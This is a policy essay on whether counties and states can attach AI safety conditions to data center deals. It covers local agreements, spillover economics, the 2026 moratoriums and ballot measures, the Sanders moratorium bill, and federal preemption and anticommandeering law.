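They also think the balance is shifting, because developers now face a shortage of very large sites, growing public opposition and rivals who want the same land and power. Some signed contracts support this and suggest that local governments can get things that matter to them. *Before Breaking Ground* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) compares ten agreements between local governments and data center developers. In Frederick County, Maryland, the developer promised more than $110 million for schools, parks, fire engines and other projects, and accepted a noise limit of 55 decibels where the zoning would have allowed 70. In return, the county froze its zoning rules for the construction period. Lancaster, Pennsylvania, got $20 million for a foundation and a clean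 energy fund in an agreement with no tax abatement.

It is less clear that local and state bodies hold most of the power. The federal government controls exports of advanced chips, and it has already forced Anthropic to take models offline. But these are powers to command, and the argument is about what governments can ask for in exchange for support. Federal support reaches data centers mainly through general tax rules, so no federal official is in a position to negotiate over it. The bargaining happens in counties and state agencies instead, though they may have less room for it in future. Tech Policy Press' *Local Governments Are Learning How to Negotiate With Data Center Developers* reports that some states are moving to restrict local negotiation while the federal government tries to clear obstacles to construction.

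### What counties ask for

The Federation of American Scientists sorted the terms of the ten agreements in its sample into categories such as taxes, roads, water, noise, jobs and foreclosure. None of the categories concerns the safety of AI models. The sample is small, but it fits the pattern of Saline Township and Box Elder County.

The provisions on compliance with the law, which all ten agreements contain in some form, might still be useful. If a developer broke an AI safety statute at the site, it might also breach its contract with the county, and the county would not need its own expertise because another body would have judged the violation. The actual clauses are less promising. The one in Warrenton, Missouri, covers only the mechanics of the bond financing. St. Louis's mentions non-discrimination and wages but not state or federal law. DeKalb, Illinois, has a standard clause on state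 and federal law but exempts the developer from later local ordinances unless it opts in.

Legal limits on land-use decisions partly explain why counties do not ask for terms on AI. But a developer can agree to a term that a county could not have imposed, so there must be another reason as well.

### Spillovers and the matching principle

Economists would point to spillovers, the benefits or costs that one community's decisions create for people elsewhere. A noise limit helps the people who live beside a data center, but a test that stops a model from helping someone make a biological weapon protects people everywhere. The host county receives a tiny share of that benefit.

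The economist Wallace Oates shaped much of the theory of how to divide public functions among levels of government. His *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism* (2002) argues for providing services at "the lowest level of government that encompasses spatially the benefits and costs". Local officials know more about which services their residents want and what those services cost to provide. Even if a central government had the same knowledge, political pressure to treat every place alike would make it hard to act on.

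*Environmental Federalism* describes how the Environmental Protection Agency cut the permitted level of arsenic in drinking water by 80 percent nationwide in 2000. A large system like New York City's could comply for less than $1 a year per household, while very small rural systems faced costs above $300. Oates thought the rule might make sense for large systems but was wasteful for small ones. He favours national or global limits for carbon dioxide, however, because its harm does not depend on where it enters the atmosphere.

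In 1996 the law professors Henry Butler and Jonathan Macey called this idea the matching principle, which holds that a regulator's territory should match the reach of the harm. They used it to argue for moving much environmental regulation away from Washington. Frontier AI risk is far more like carbon dioxide than arsenic because the harm can cross borders. Someone could use a model running in Michigan to attack a hospital in Ohio or Australia, so the principle calls for at least a national regulator and, strictly applied, an international one.

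The principle has exceptions. *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century* (Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart, 2024) reviews a model in which local decisions turn out well even though pollution crosses borders. A community gains by taxing polluting investment until some of it leaves, because only part of the pollution drifts back. This gain offsets the usual temptation to cut taxes. The exception does not apply to frontier AI, because a county that drives a data center away is just as exposed to the AI models as before.

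### Two counties and one safety condition

Suppose a developer negotiating a data center deal can choose between equally good sites in two counties, and the host county gains 20. A safety condition, such as outside testing of every model the developer runs, would cost the developer 3 and be worth 30 to the whole country. Split roughly evenly among the country's 3,000 or so counties, that benefit comes to 0.01 for each.

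Because the sites are equal, the developer chooses whichever county lets it avoid paying the 3. If both counties treat it alike, it chooses between them at random, so each county has an even chance of getting 20, which is worth 10 on average.

| | County B asks for the condition | County B does not ask |
|---|---|---|
| County A asks | A gets 10.01, B gets 10.01 | A gets 0, B gets 20 |
| County A does not ask | A gets 20, B gets 0 | A gets 10, B gets 10 |

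A does better by staying quiet whatever it expects B to do. It gets 20 rather than 10.01 if B asks, and 10 rather than nothing if B stays quiet. The same is true for B, so neither asks, and the country misses a net gain of 27. Public-spirited commissioners in one county could not change this alone, because their condition would send the developer next door and protect nobody. The two counties could agree to ask together, but the agreement would be worth only 0.01 to each. If the units are millions of dollars, that is $10,000, which might not cover the legal fees.

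If Congress required the condition everywhere, the developer would pay 3 in either county and could not avoid this by switching. Each county would keep its even chance of 20, and the country would gain the 27. This works as long as the project is worth more than 3 to the developer and the rule covers every place the developer might go. If the rule covered only American sites, the developer could avoid it by choosing a cheap site abroad. A rule that applied to the developer wherever its computers were would be harder to avoid.

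Now suppose that A's site is much better, perhaps because it can get power two years sooner, and that this advantage is worth 10 to the developer. A can demand terms that cost the developer up to 10 without losing the project, which is more than enough to cover the safety condition. But A could also take the 10 in cash or fire engines. Using 3 of it on the safety condition would return only 0.01 to A's residents, so a county that looks only after its residents still will not ask for the condition. Public-spirited commissioners could now secure it at a net cost to their residents of 2.99. A national government could also pay A slightly more than 2.99 to include it.

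Such a payment resembles the matching grant that Oates proposed for spillovers, in which the central government pays part of the cost of a local service. The central government's share rises with the spillover. Here the county receives one three-thousandth of the benefit, so the grant would have to cover nearly the whole cost, and the program would effectively be national.

Sites with this kind of advantage may be few. Masley estimates that frontier training happens at perhaps a dozen campuses, and he knows of no local refusal that has affected any of them.

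### Whether competition is to blame

The two-county result looks like a race to the bottom, in which governments weaken their rules to attract business until all of them are worse off. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* treats local data center policy as this kind of collective action problem. In its example, after a project met opposition in Memphis, Tennessee, the developer moved it across the state line, where it affects the same people's air and water.

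Richard Revesz, a law professor, has argued since 1992 that competition among governments is usually not harmful. In *Federalism and Environmental Regulation* (1997), he asks why competition among states to host companies should be harmful when competition among sellers of ordinary goods is not. He relies on a model from Oates and Schwab's *Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions* (1988), in which communities compete for investment by setting a tax rate and a pollution limit. Each community tightens its limit until tightening it further would cost its residents more in wages than the cleaner air is worth to them. In the model, this is also the best result for society as a whole.

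The two counties illustrate his point. Suppose a noise limit also costs the developer 3 but is worth 5 to the host. A county can demand the limit and cut its tax bill by 3, which leaves the developer no worse off and the residents better off by 2. Both counties will make that offer, so the noise limit survives competition. The same trade for the safety condition would cost the host 3 and return 0.01. The counties don't ask for the condition because almost all of its benefit goes elsewhere. A county with no rival wouldn't ask for it either, since it could always take the 3 in cash.

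Revesz makes the same distinction. The Oates and Schwab model assumes that no pollution crosses borders, and he calls the cross-border harm argument for federal regulation "analytically unimpeachable" where states cannot bargain with one another. But he objects that federal law has dealt with such harm badly. Under the Clean Air Act, a state can meet the air quality standards because tall factory chimneys near its border send pollution into neighbouring states. Congress could make a similar mistake with AI if it set safety terms for each large data center but left developers free to run the same models in smaller ones.

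He also warns that a federal minimum standard shifts competition to other areas. If a pollution rule raises costs in one state but not another, the first may respond by relaxing its worker safety rules. This is a smaller worry for AI testing because the cost would be the same at every American site, so no county would need to make up for it.

Revesz's critics dispute his model's assumptions. Swire (1996), in *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability*, agrees that competition usually makes rules laxer but doubts that the result is desirable. The model assumes that officials can measure every cost and benefit, that no harm crosses borders, and that officials carry out their citizens' wishes. The Box Elder commissioners had no independent assessment of the campus's effect on national security, so they clearly could not measure every cost and benefit. The risks of frontier AI also cross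 borders.

The evidence favors Revesz more, at least for pollution. Oates describes several studies of the 1980s, when the Reagan administration handed some environmental duties to the states. None found that environmental quality or spending on pollution control fell as a result. But those states were protecting air and water that their own residents used, so the studies are weak evidence about a harm that falls almost entirely on outsiders.

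Spillovers can also make local governments too strict. Swire describes "not in my back yard" opposition as a race to the bottom in reverse, in which local objections block facilities whose total benefits exceed their costs. Kevin Frazier of the Abundance Institute applies the idea to data centers in *States shouldn’t reap AI benefits without bearing costs* (Washington Examiner, 2026), arguing that states that refuse them push construction to less efficient places and leave the whole nation to bear the costs. If spillovers lead counties to neglect AI risk, they may also lead counties to neglect the national value of computing capacity.

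### Whether anyone else can act

Only the county can withhold its own approval, but a legislature can get the same safety test without offering land, by ordering developers to carry it out, as the European Union already does. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes national rules under which companies would notify the government before a frontier training run, report on their security and large data centers, and share safety test results. To make companies take part, a government could reserve the newest AI chips for those that do. These chips are scarce and harder to replace than anything a county can offer.

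Governments other than counties can act, but the U.S. federal government has mostly chosen to rely on voluntary testing. Someone who expects Congress to keep failing to act has a reason to value local bargaining power, even as a poor substitute.

The power is also not lost, since counties use it to bargain for fire services, farmland and quieter cooling fans. If they used it for AI safety instead, the people living beside the data center would have to give up some of these benefits.

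### The case for leaving them separate

The opposing view is that the separation is not a problem, because governments divide responsibilities all the time. A building inspector checks the wiring in a pharmaceutical factory but does not approve the medicines, and this does not make patients less safe. Specialised work is also cheaper when one office does it for everybody. Daniel Esty argued in *Revitalizing Environmental Federalism* (1996) that environmental science has large economies of scale. The argument is stronger for AI, since few people can test a frontier model and CAISI employs only a small number of them.

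A drug company generally cannot sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration has approved it, so the building inspector can ignore the medicine. No American official routinely decides whether a developer may release a frontier model. The comparison with medicines is therefore a good argument for separation when there is a strong national regulator, but a much weaker one for the current arrangement. Esty later wrote in the *New York University Law Review* that how governments regulate generally matters much more than where. If he is right, people worried about AI would do better to improve the national rules than to apply them through county contracts.

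A deal also covers only one building, but models can move between sites. A developer can train a model in one state and copy the finished files to data centers in others. If Saline Township had demanded tests of every model that ran there, OpenAI could have run the untested ones somewhere else. The safety condition in the two-county example was worth 30 because it covered every model the developer ran. A condition limited to one building might still cost 3 and be worth almost nothing. The exceptions are protections tied to the building itself, such as safeguards against the theft of model files, a right of entry for inspectors, and a way to confirm that the computers have stopped.

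The company that signs a local agreement is often a landlord. Developers such as Equinix and Digital Realty build data centers that other companies use, and local contracts often let the occupant change without the government's consent. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Marysville, Ohio, allows the developer to assign its agreement to affiliates, merger partners and buyers of its assets without approval. Cedar Rapids, Iowa, requires consent for most transfers but exempts leases. Frederick County is stricter. It must approve any transfer, although it may not refuse unreasonably, and the obligations bind later owners of the land. Even these terms would not bind a company like OpenAI at Saline, which is a customer of the tenant.

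Having many different local safety terms could also be worse than having none. *Why not take the AI fight to the ground*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes a proposal to ask a county commissioner to add a clause against "untested models" to a data center ban, mainly to make people think about what the phrase means. Another participant replies that the danger is global, so a local ban may do nothing if the data center moves, and may do harm if it moves beyond the reach of local law. If a hundred counties each defined "tested" differently, the differences would cost developers money without making anyone much safer. A company could advertise that it had passed an easy local test, and a county that disliked data centers for other reasons could write a test that nobody could pass.

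A clause requiring the developer to meet a national standard would avoid most of these problems, but Congress has not enacted a mandatory one. For now, the clause would have to use a standard from California, New York, Illinois or the European Union.

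## Can local refusals and conditions serve AI safety?

Counties and townships have seldom, if ever, used a data center deal to ask for AI safety terms, but in 2025 and 2026 many turned data centers away. Some people who worry about AI want to join that opposition because it has stopped projects while bills to regulate AI models have moved slowly through Congress. Local refusals could help by leaving frontier developers with less computing capacity, and the anger behind them might also push governments to regulate the models.

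### Projects blocked and paused

Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* reports that the news site Heatmap counted more than 25 data center cancellations in 2025 that followed local opposition, worth over $50 billion in total. About 40 percent of the projects that met opposition were cancelled. The average cancelled project was worth roughly $2 billion, a small fraction of Saline's latest valuation, so opponents seem mostly to have stopped projects smaller than the largest AI campuses. This comparison is rough because a project's stated value can grow several times over, as Saline's did.

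Howell Township in southern Michigan has about 8,000 residents. In September 2025, hundreds of people came to a planning commission meeting about a proposed billion-dollar data center, reportedly for Meta. More than a hundred of them spoke against it, and the meeting ran past 2 a.m. In November the township adopted a six-month moratorium on approving or building data centers, and the developer later withdrew.

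By July 2026, at least 100 localities had approved moratoriums and at least 15 states had considered them, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026). New York became the first state to impose one, through an executive order that pauses state environmental permits for up to a year for data centers that use at least 50 megawatts. Meanwhile, the Department of Environmental Conservation must look for rules to address concerns about how data centers operate. Brookings mentions no role for the new office in the Department of Financial Services that will oversee frontier developers. Maine's legislature passed a bill to bar permits until November 2027, but the governor vetoed it because it did not exempt one project that had strong local support.

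### The November 2026 votes

In April 2026, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, passed the country's first referendum against data centers by about two to one (Katzenberger, 2026, *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum*). On November 3, voters favoured limits in 40 of 41 local measures, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). They approved 27 restrictive measures, of which five banned data centers outright, twelve banned most of them or only large ones, and three imposed six-month moratoriums. They also defeated 13 measures that would have helped data centers, including four rezonings that the city council of Wilmington, Ohio, had already approved.

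Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, counted 47 measures, partly because he included more of Maine's moratorium votes. He found that the restrictive side won 46 of them. He also calculated how support varied by type of measure.

| Kind of measure | Number | Average vote for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory votes on whether to have data centers | 10 | 81% |
| Votes on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
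| Bans on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratoriums and pauses | 7 | 74% |
| Bans above a size or power limit | 14 | 71% |
| Rules about procedure that do not mention data centers | 5 | 51% |
| Bond required before a tax break | 1 | 87% |

The restrictive side lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where about 75 percent of the 430 voters rejected a procedural rule requiring an independent review and public hearing before approval of large industrial projects. A requirement that AI models pass outside tests might seem just as abstract to voters. The bond measure in Perry, Ohio, is more encouraging for supporters of local conditions. It requires very large data centers that seek certain tax breaks to give the community a financial guarantee first. Voters there attached a condition to a subsidy, and local officials usually have the most legal freedom over subsidies. But the condition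 protects the community's money, and none of the measures that Bonatesta lists concerns how a developer tests or secures its models.

### The lawsuit in Trenton, Ohio

About 80 percent of voters in Trenton approved Issue 17, which amended the city charter to ban data centers that draw more than 25 megawatts. Prologis, a real-estate developer, was already building one designed for 250 megawatts, reportedly linked to Amazon Web Services. On November 12, Prologis sued the city in federal court.

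According to Giella (2026), *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US*, Trenton changed its zoning in 2025 to allow data centers in the district and issued Prologis a zoning certificate that December. Prologis says it has since spent more than $42 million. It argues that under Ohio law, a developer that has valid permits and has spent heavily in reliance on them gains a vested right, which later rules cannot take away. It also calls the amendment unconstitutional. Lawyers for residents had demanded on November 9, 2026, that the city revoke the certificate. By November 17, the city had said it would defend the lawsuit but was still considering the residents' demand.

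In Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, the planning commission approved a data center 5–0 on the day Prologis sued. The city had tightened its zoning in October, but the commission's chairman said the commission had to apply the old rules because the developers had applied before the change. Box Elder County's moratorium similarly exempts Stratos. If Prologis wins, local bans will mostly affect projects that do not yet have permits, and developers will keep the campuses approved before the backlash. A ruling for Trenton would give voters much more power by letting them stop a project already under construction.

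### Electricity bills, water and AI itself

Most of the reasons voters gave were local. In a TrueDot.ai survey just before the election, 23 percent named higher electricity bills as their worry about data centers, 15 percent named harms from AI, 15 percent strain on the grid and 13 percent water use. "AI harms" could mean lost jobs, deepfakes or human extinction, so presumably fewer than 15 percent had frontier AI risk in mind. OpenAI paid for the survey and might welcome the finding that voters are angry about something other than AI. But Brookings's summary of other polling is similar, with environmental damage, costs and unwelcome neighbors as the most common worries.

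Water got more attention in public meetings and press coverage. Almost two-thirds of the speakers at Howell mentioned it, and Heatmap found it was the reason cited most often in press accounts. Understanding AI, however, argues that data centers use little water compared with factories or farms. Governing reported that residents of Monterey Park, California, where voters banned data centers, warned of noise, air pollution and higher electricity rates.

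Voters also oppose data centers more when they are closer to home. In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split 40 to 40 on building them nationally, but 52 percent opposed them in the state and 65 percent in their own town. Someone who mainly feared AI models would have little reason to mind a nearby data center more than a distant one. Understanding AI cites a similar observation from *Wired* that factories making servers and electrical equipment for data centers face almost no opposition.

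It is hard to tell how much data centers influenced votes for candidates. In NBC's exit poll, 56 percent of voters called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but the question combined two subjects that voters seem to treat differently, judging by the local evidence. Wording also affects the results. TrueDot asked a random half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57 percent answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and only 33 percent said yes. Of the whole sample, 3 percent called data centers the most important issue.

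### AI Now's proposals for cities and states

The AI Now Institute has tried to connect the two concerns. Its *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* (2026) is mainly a guide to stopping data centers, but its local, state and federal parts each have a section called "Protect Constituents from AI Harms".

AI Now's local section is about AI that cities use or can regulate within their borders. AI Now advises cities to avoid algorithms in decisions about people's lives, such as who receives healthcare or unemployment assistance. If cities do use them, it says they should tell people beforehand, let them opt out and let them appeal to a human. It also wants cities to ban facial recognition, the use of surveillance data to set wages, and software that landlords use to coordinate rents. Jersey City, Philadelphia, Minneapolis and San Francisco have already banned the rent software. AI Now says cities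 that buy AI should write enforceable conditions into the contract and cancel it if the vendor breaks them.

Those purchasing conditions come closest to a safety clause in a data center deal, since the city would be bargaining with an AI company over its product. But the city sets them as a customer, and a county that hosts a data center may buy nothing from the company whose models run there.

AI Now goes further in its proposals for states, which include banning uses such as predictive policing and military applications, and requiring AI companies to accept independent testing from data collection through deployment. Such testing could help with frontier AI risk, though AI Now does not present it as a response to that risk. State law would impose these obligations whether or not a data center was approved. AI Now generally prefers laws to agreements between a developer and a community,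 because the terms of one agreement do not carry over to the next project.

### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced a bill on March 25, 2026, that would make the connection in federal law. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, introduced the House version in June with nine cosponsors, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Brookings reports that the legislation has gained little support in Congress.

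The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centers on the day it became law. It covers any site used to develop or run AI models at scale. It also covers sites above 20 megawatts with very power-hungry server racks or liquid cooling, whatever they run. Work could resume only after Congress had passed one or more laws that:

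- have the federal government review and approve AI products before release, so that they are safe and effective and do not threaten health, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity";
- prevent job displacement from AI and share the wealth of AI companies with the public;
- ensure that new or upgraded data centers do not raise consumers' electricity bills, harm the environment or receive government subsidies, that they create union jobs, and that affected communities can reject them;
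- expressly end the moratorium.

Only the first of these conditions concerns the safety of models, and it is demanding. Even the FRONTIER Act would not meet it, because developers would not need permission for each release. But Congress cannot bind its successors, so a later majority could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions.

The ban on subsidies would also end the tax breaks to which a state or county might attach a safety condition, although communities could still refuse a project. The Energy Department would publish quarterly reports on every AI data center, covering its finances, power use and agreements with government bodies, and could issue subpoenas and inspect sites. This would give safety officials a national list of sites, which the FRONTIER Act's registry would not, but the reports need not identify the models running at each site.

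The bill would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to any country without comparable laws. Those laws would have to cover jobs, wealth and data centers as well as AI safety, so probably no country would qualify at first.

### The argument over joining the opposition

Understanding AI calls a San Francisco protest on March 21, 2026, the largest AI safety protest in American history. About 200 people came, fewer than attended a planning meeting in one Michigan township. People who want to ally with data center opponents cite such differences in turnout. Citizens can vote on a rezoning but not on the release of a model. Sanders's bill offers local activists a halt to construction and safety advocates something to bargain with.

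Nat Purser, a policy advocate at the consumer group Public Knowledge, shares many of Sanders's worries but opposes the bill. In Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, she describes it as an attempt to limit buildings in order to limit computing capacity and so slow the models, with each step weakening the effect. She would rather Congress protect employees who report dangers and fund a safety institute that could require evaluations of frontier models. One reader replied that the bill is useful even if it never passes, because it introduces people worried about jobs or the environment to the wider risks of AI while taking their own concerns seriously.

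A common objection among people worried about AI is that a moratorium leaves existing data centers running. This is true of local moratoriums, but the federal bill might do more. It bans "upgrading" without defining the term, and it counts server racks as part of a data center. If a court treated replacing old servers with faster ones as an upgrade, the ban would begin to affect existing centers within a few years. The ban would also stop half-built campuses, because construction could not "commence or proceed". Even so, companies could keep improving their algorithms during the pause and then expand quickly when it ended. The value of the added time would depend on what safety researchers and governments did with it.

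### Whether refused projects move elsewhere

The best-known example is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which built a supercomputer in Memphis, Tennessee. Residents there already had unusually high cancer risk and feared that the company's turbines would make the air worse. Brookings reports that a community group began its own pollution monitoring and that the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI. The AI Now Institute's example of a project that crossed the state line also involves xAI, and is based on a January 2026 news report that the company planned a $20 billion data center in Mississippi.

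"Moved" may be too strong a word, because the Memphis supercomputer already existed when xAI announced the Mississippi project. Resistance at most changed where the company put its next building. AI Now also does not show that resistance was the reason, and cheaper land, available power or Mississippi's tax terms could also explain the choice. Either way, the case gives little reason to expect local refusals to slow frontier AI. xAI kept its existing capacity and planned a large addition nearby, under officials whom Memphis residents cannot vote out.

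Other cases are harder to interpret. After withdrawing from Matthews, North Carolina, a developer proposed what Understanding AI describes as a similar data center about a hundred miles north in Stokes County. A reader objected that the Matthews site was 120 acres and the Stokes site 1,800, next to a coal power plant. If so, the Stokes project may not be a replacement for the Matthews one, but the developer still ended up seeking more land. Purser's example is Singapore, which paused new data centers from 2019 to 2022 while Microsoft, Google and Amazon committed billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Some of that money would probably have gone to those countries anyway as demand grew.

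It is unclear how many of the projects cancelled in 2025 reappeared elsewhere. A project that moves may still lose months, which could matter if many frontier campuses were delayed at once. Masley knew of no frontier campus that a refusal had affected, so this has probably not happened yet.

### Whether AI safety becomes a partisan cause

Purser also warns that a moratorium led by progressives could make AI safety a left-wing issue just when it needs support from both parties. The House bill, which ties a pause on construction to AI safety, has so far attracted only Democratic sponsors. Opposition to the data centers themselves is much broader. In CBS News's exit poll, 87 percent of Democrats, 78 percent of independents and 62 percent of Republicans opposed having a data center in their community. Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan, backed a one-year moratorium,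 while Democrats considering a presidential run in 2028 avoided Sanders's proposal, according to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026).

The prospective alliance is also uneasy on the left. Brian Merchant, who writes about labour and technology, told Understanding AI that Sanders's talk of existential risk was "alienating" to some on the labour left, where many think AI companies exaggerate what their products can do. Some safety advocates, meanwhile, think the complaints about water are wrong and do not want their cause associated with them.

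Candidates who campaigned against data centers did well in November. Sherrod Brown won an Ohio Senate seat after running advertisements that called his opponent the face of data centers in the state, and Gina Hinojosa became governor-elect of Texas after promising to halt new approvals. Lundry thinks the election was about the cost of living and that data centers were the part of it voters could see. If politicians agree, they have more reason to act on electricity bills than on AI models. In September, the House passed a bill about who should pay for data centers' power.

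## How far can Washington override or dictate local deal terms?

Local opposition blocked or delayed an estimated $156 billion of data center projects in 2025, according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*. That is about three times Heatmap's total for cancellations, presumably because it includes delays. A national government might step in to override local refusals so that companies can build, or to add national safety terms to local approvals. People often confuse these two aims, but overriding refusals can get in the way of safety terms, because a company that can build without a township's consent has no reason to accept conditions to get it.

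Since 2025 the federal government has mostly tried to get data centers built. President Trump ordered agencies in July 2025 to speed up federal permits for them. On August 31, 2026, he wrote that communities that turn them away will "end up being backwards and poor", as Christian Britschgi reports in the libertarian magazine Reason. The voluntary model tests of 2026 apply to AI developers, not building sites. No federal measure in this period seems to have attached an AI safety term to a local approval or taken away a township's power to refuse a data center.

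Congress could override or dictate local deal terms by displacing state law, attaching conditions to grants, levying taxes or regulating companies. It cannot order states or counties to carry out its policies.

### Displacing state and local law

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law prevails over conflicting state and local law. Congress still needs a constitutional power to act, which for data centers would be its power over interstate commerce. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court held that this power let Congress ban marijuana that Californians grew at home for their own medical use, because the combined effect of such growing reaches the national market. A campus that costs billions of dollars and serves customers in every state is an easier case. Congress could probably give companies a federal right to build data centers that meet certain standards, and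 void local rules that stand in the way.

Reason cites the Telecommunications Act of 1996 as a precedent. Under that law, local governments still decide where cell towers go, but they cannot block mobile service altogether or reject a tower because of its radio emissions if those emissions meet federal limits. A similar law for data centers could leave siting to counties but forbid them to consider the dangers of AI models. That would be reasonable if a national regulator set binding safety standards for the models, as the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) does for radio emissions. Without such standards, the law would only remove one more place where people could raise concerns about those dangers.

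The Trump administration has asked Congress to preempt state AI laws but not zoning. In his order of December 11, 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), the president told two advisers to draft the legislation, but not to propose preempting lawful state AI laws on child safety, on states' own use of AI, or on "AI compute and data center infrastructure, other than generally applicable permitting reforms". The exception for permitting reforms is unclear, but it seems to allow changes that apply to all kinds of projects.

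The White House published the resulting recommendations in March 2026 as its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It wanted Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon", without overriding state zoning laws that determine where AI infrastructure goes. It also advised against creating any new federal body to write AI rules. If Congress followed these recommendations, a state could control where a data center is built but not how a developer builds the models inside it. A developer could then argue that a model-testing clause in a county's siting agreement regulated AI development rather than land use.

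Neither document changes state law. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, explains that a president generally cannot preempt state laws by order, and that the December order does not try to. The order directs officials to look for other ways to preempt them. The FCC, for example, was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state laws. An agency can do that only with authority from Congress, and Bullock finds almost no expert who thinks the FCC has such authority over AI.

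The order also created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. One of its theories is that some of these laws burden interstate commerce so heavily that they are invalid even though Congress has not acted. Bullock expects this theory to fail against the main frontier safety laws. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court mostly limited it to laws that favor a state's own businesses, and California's SB 53 does not do that. The order's exception for child safety laws covers only the proposed legislation, not the lawsuits. In a case unrelated to data centers, the Justice Department filed a statement in August 2026 supporting xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on AI tools that generate fake nude images, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026).

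A bill from Representative Tom Barrett, a Michigan Republican, would bar the head of any federal agency from acting to "override, bypass, or displace" state or local authority over siting data centers on non-federal land. The *Protecting Local Control of Data Centers Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would also bar agencies from making federal funds for those data centers depend on a state or local government giving up that authority.

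The bill is narrower than its title suggests. It restrains only agencies, so a later Congress could still preempt local zoning by statute. It does not cover federal land, where the government is the landlord and could make safety tests a condition of the lease. It covers land use and permits but not taxes, so it would not stop Congress or an agency from using grants to influence tax abatements. It also would not have helped Saline Township, which gave way to a developer suing under Michigan law.

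### Why Congress cannot give orders to states and counties

The Supreme Court calls this limit the anticommandeering doctrine. It first struck down a federal law on this ground in *New York v. United States* (1992). The law required any state that failed to arrange for the disposal of its own low-level radioactive waste to take ownership of the waste or regulate it as Congress instructed. The Court held that Congress may regulate individuals but may not instruct state governments to regulate them. It upheld the parts of the law that gave states money for meeting deadlines and let disposal sites refuse waste from states that missed them.

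*Printz v. United States* (1997) extended the rule to local officials. The Brady Act required local police chiefs and sheriffs to run background checks on handgun buyers until a national system was ready. Two sheriffs, from Montana and Arizona, sued and won. The Court treated them as part of their states' governments and applied the rule even though the task was temporary and fairly small. A county assessor or a township board would have the same protection.

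The most important court case for tax breaks is *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2018). A federal law forbade states to "authorize" sports gambling. New Jersey repealed its ban for adults betting at racetracks and Atlantic City casinos, and the sports leagues sued. The Court reasoned that forbidding a state to repeal its ban is as much a federal command as ordering it to pass one. It rejected the argument that the law commanded nothing because it only told states what they could not do.

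The leagues and the federal government also argued that the law was ordinary preemption. According to SCOTUSblog, the majority answered that preemption must rest on "a federal law that regulates the conduct of private actors", and that the law was a direct command to the states. The Congressional Research Service (2018) likewise concludes that Congress can displace state law only when it regulates private actors itself.

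Midpage's case digest *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Assn* lists the main exceptions to the doctrine. *Hodel* (1981) upheld a mining law that let each state choose between running its own program to federal standards and leaving regulation to federal officials. *Reno v. Condon* (2000) upheld a privacy law that applied equally to state motor vehicle offices and to private companies that traded in the same data. Congress may also make state utility regulators consider a federal standard, an exception that matters mostly for electricity.

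### Conditions on federal money

Congress can pay states to do things it could not order them to do. In the leading case, *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a law that withheld 5 percent of federal highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. Under *Dole*, the spending must serve the general welfare. The condition must be clear enough for a state to know what it is accepting, relate to the purpose of the program, and not require the state to violate the Constitution. The Court added that a large enough financial inducement might become compulsion.

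In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Court found for the first time that a federal funding condition compelled states. The Affordable Care Act offered states money to expand Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. A state that declined could also lose all its existing Medicaid money, which for the average state was more than 10 percent of its budget. In the drinking-age case, South Dakota stood to lose less than half of 1 percent of its budget. The Court did not say where between those figures the limit lies.

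Both cases concerned conditions that Congress wrote. In the December 2025 order, by contrast, the president told agencies to add conditions to money that Congress had already provided. The order's main target is the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), for which Congress set aside $42.45 billion in 2021. In June 2025 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department office that runs BEAD, withdrew its approval for states to spend the money on anything except building networks. Bullock puts the amount affected at more than $21 billion. The order told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws and make states with such laws ineligible for that money, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

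Other agencies were to consider similar conditions for their own discretionary grants. A state that already had such a law might keep its grant by signing a binding agreement not to enforce it while the grant lasted. The order's grant provisions do not include its exception for data center laws. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank cited in The Regulatory Review, called such an exception an "easy inclusion" that the administration left out. So a state that required AI safety tests at data centers could, in principle, escape the proposed preemption and still lose grants.

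It is uncertain whether NTIA may do this. The main objection is that Congress set a formula for dividing the money and did not let NTIA withhold it over unrelated policies. Stephanie Weiner, a former NTIA chief counsel, made a similar point about an earlier dispute over states' broadband affordability laws. She told the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, which supports community-owned networks, that NTIA has wide discretion over BEAD terms but must have legal authority to impose them (*Withholding BEAD Funds Because of State Affordability Laws On Shaky Legal Ground*).

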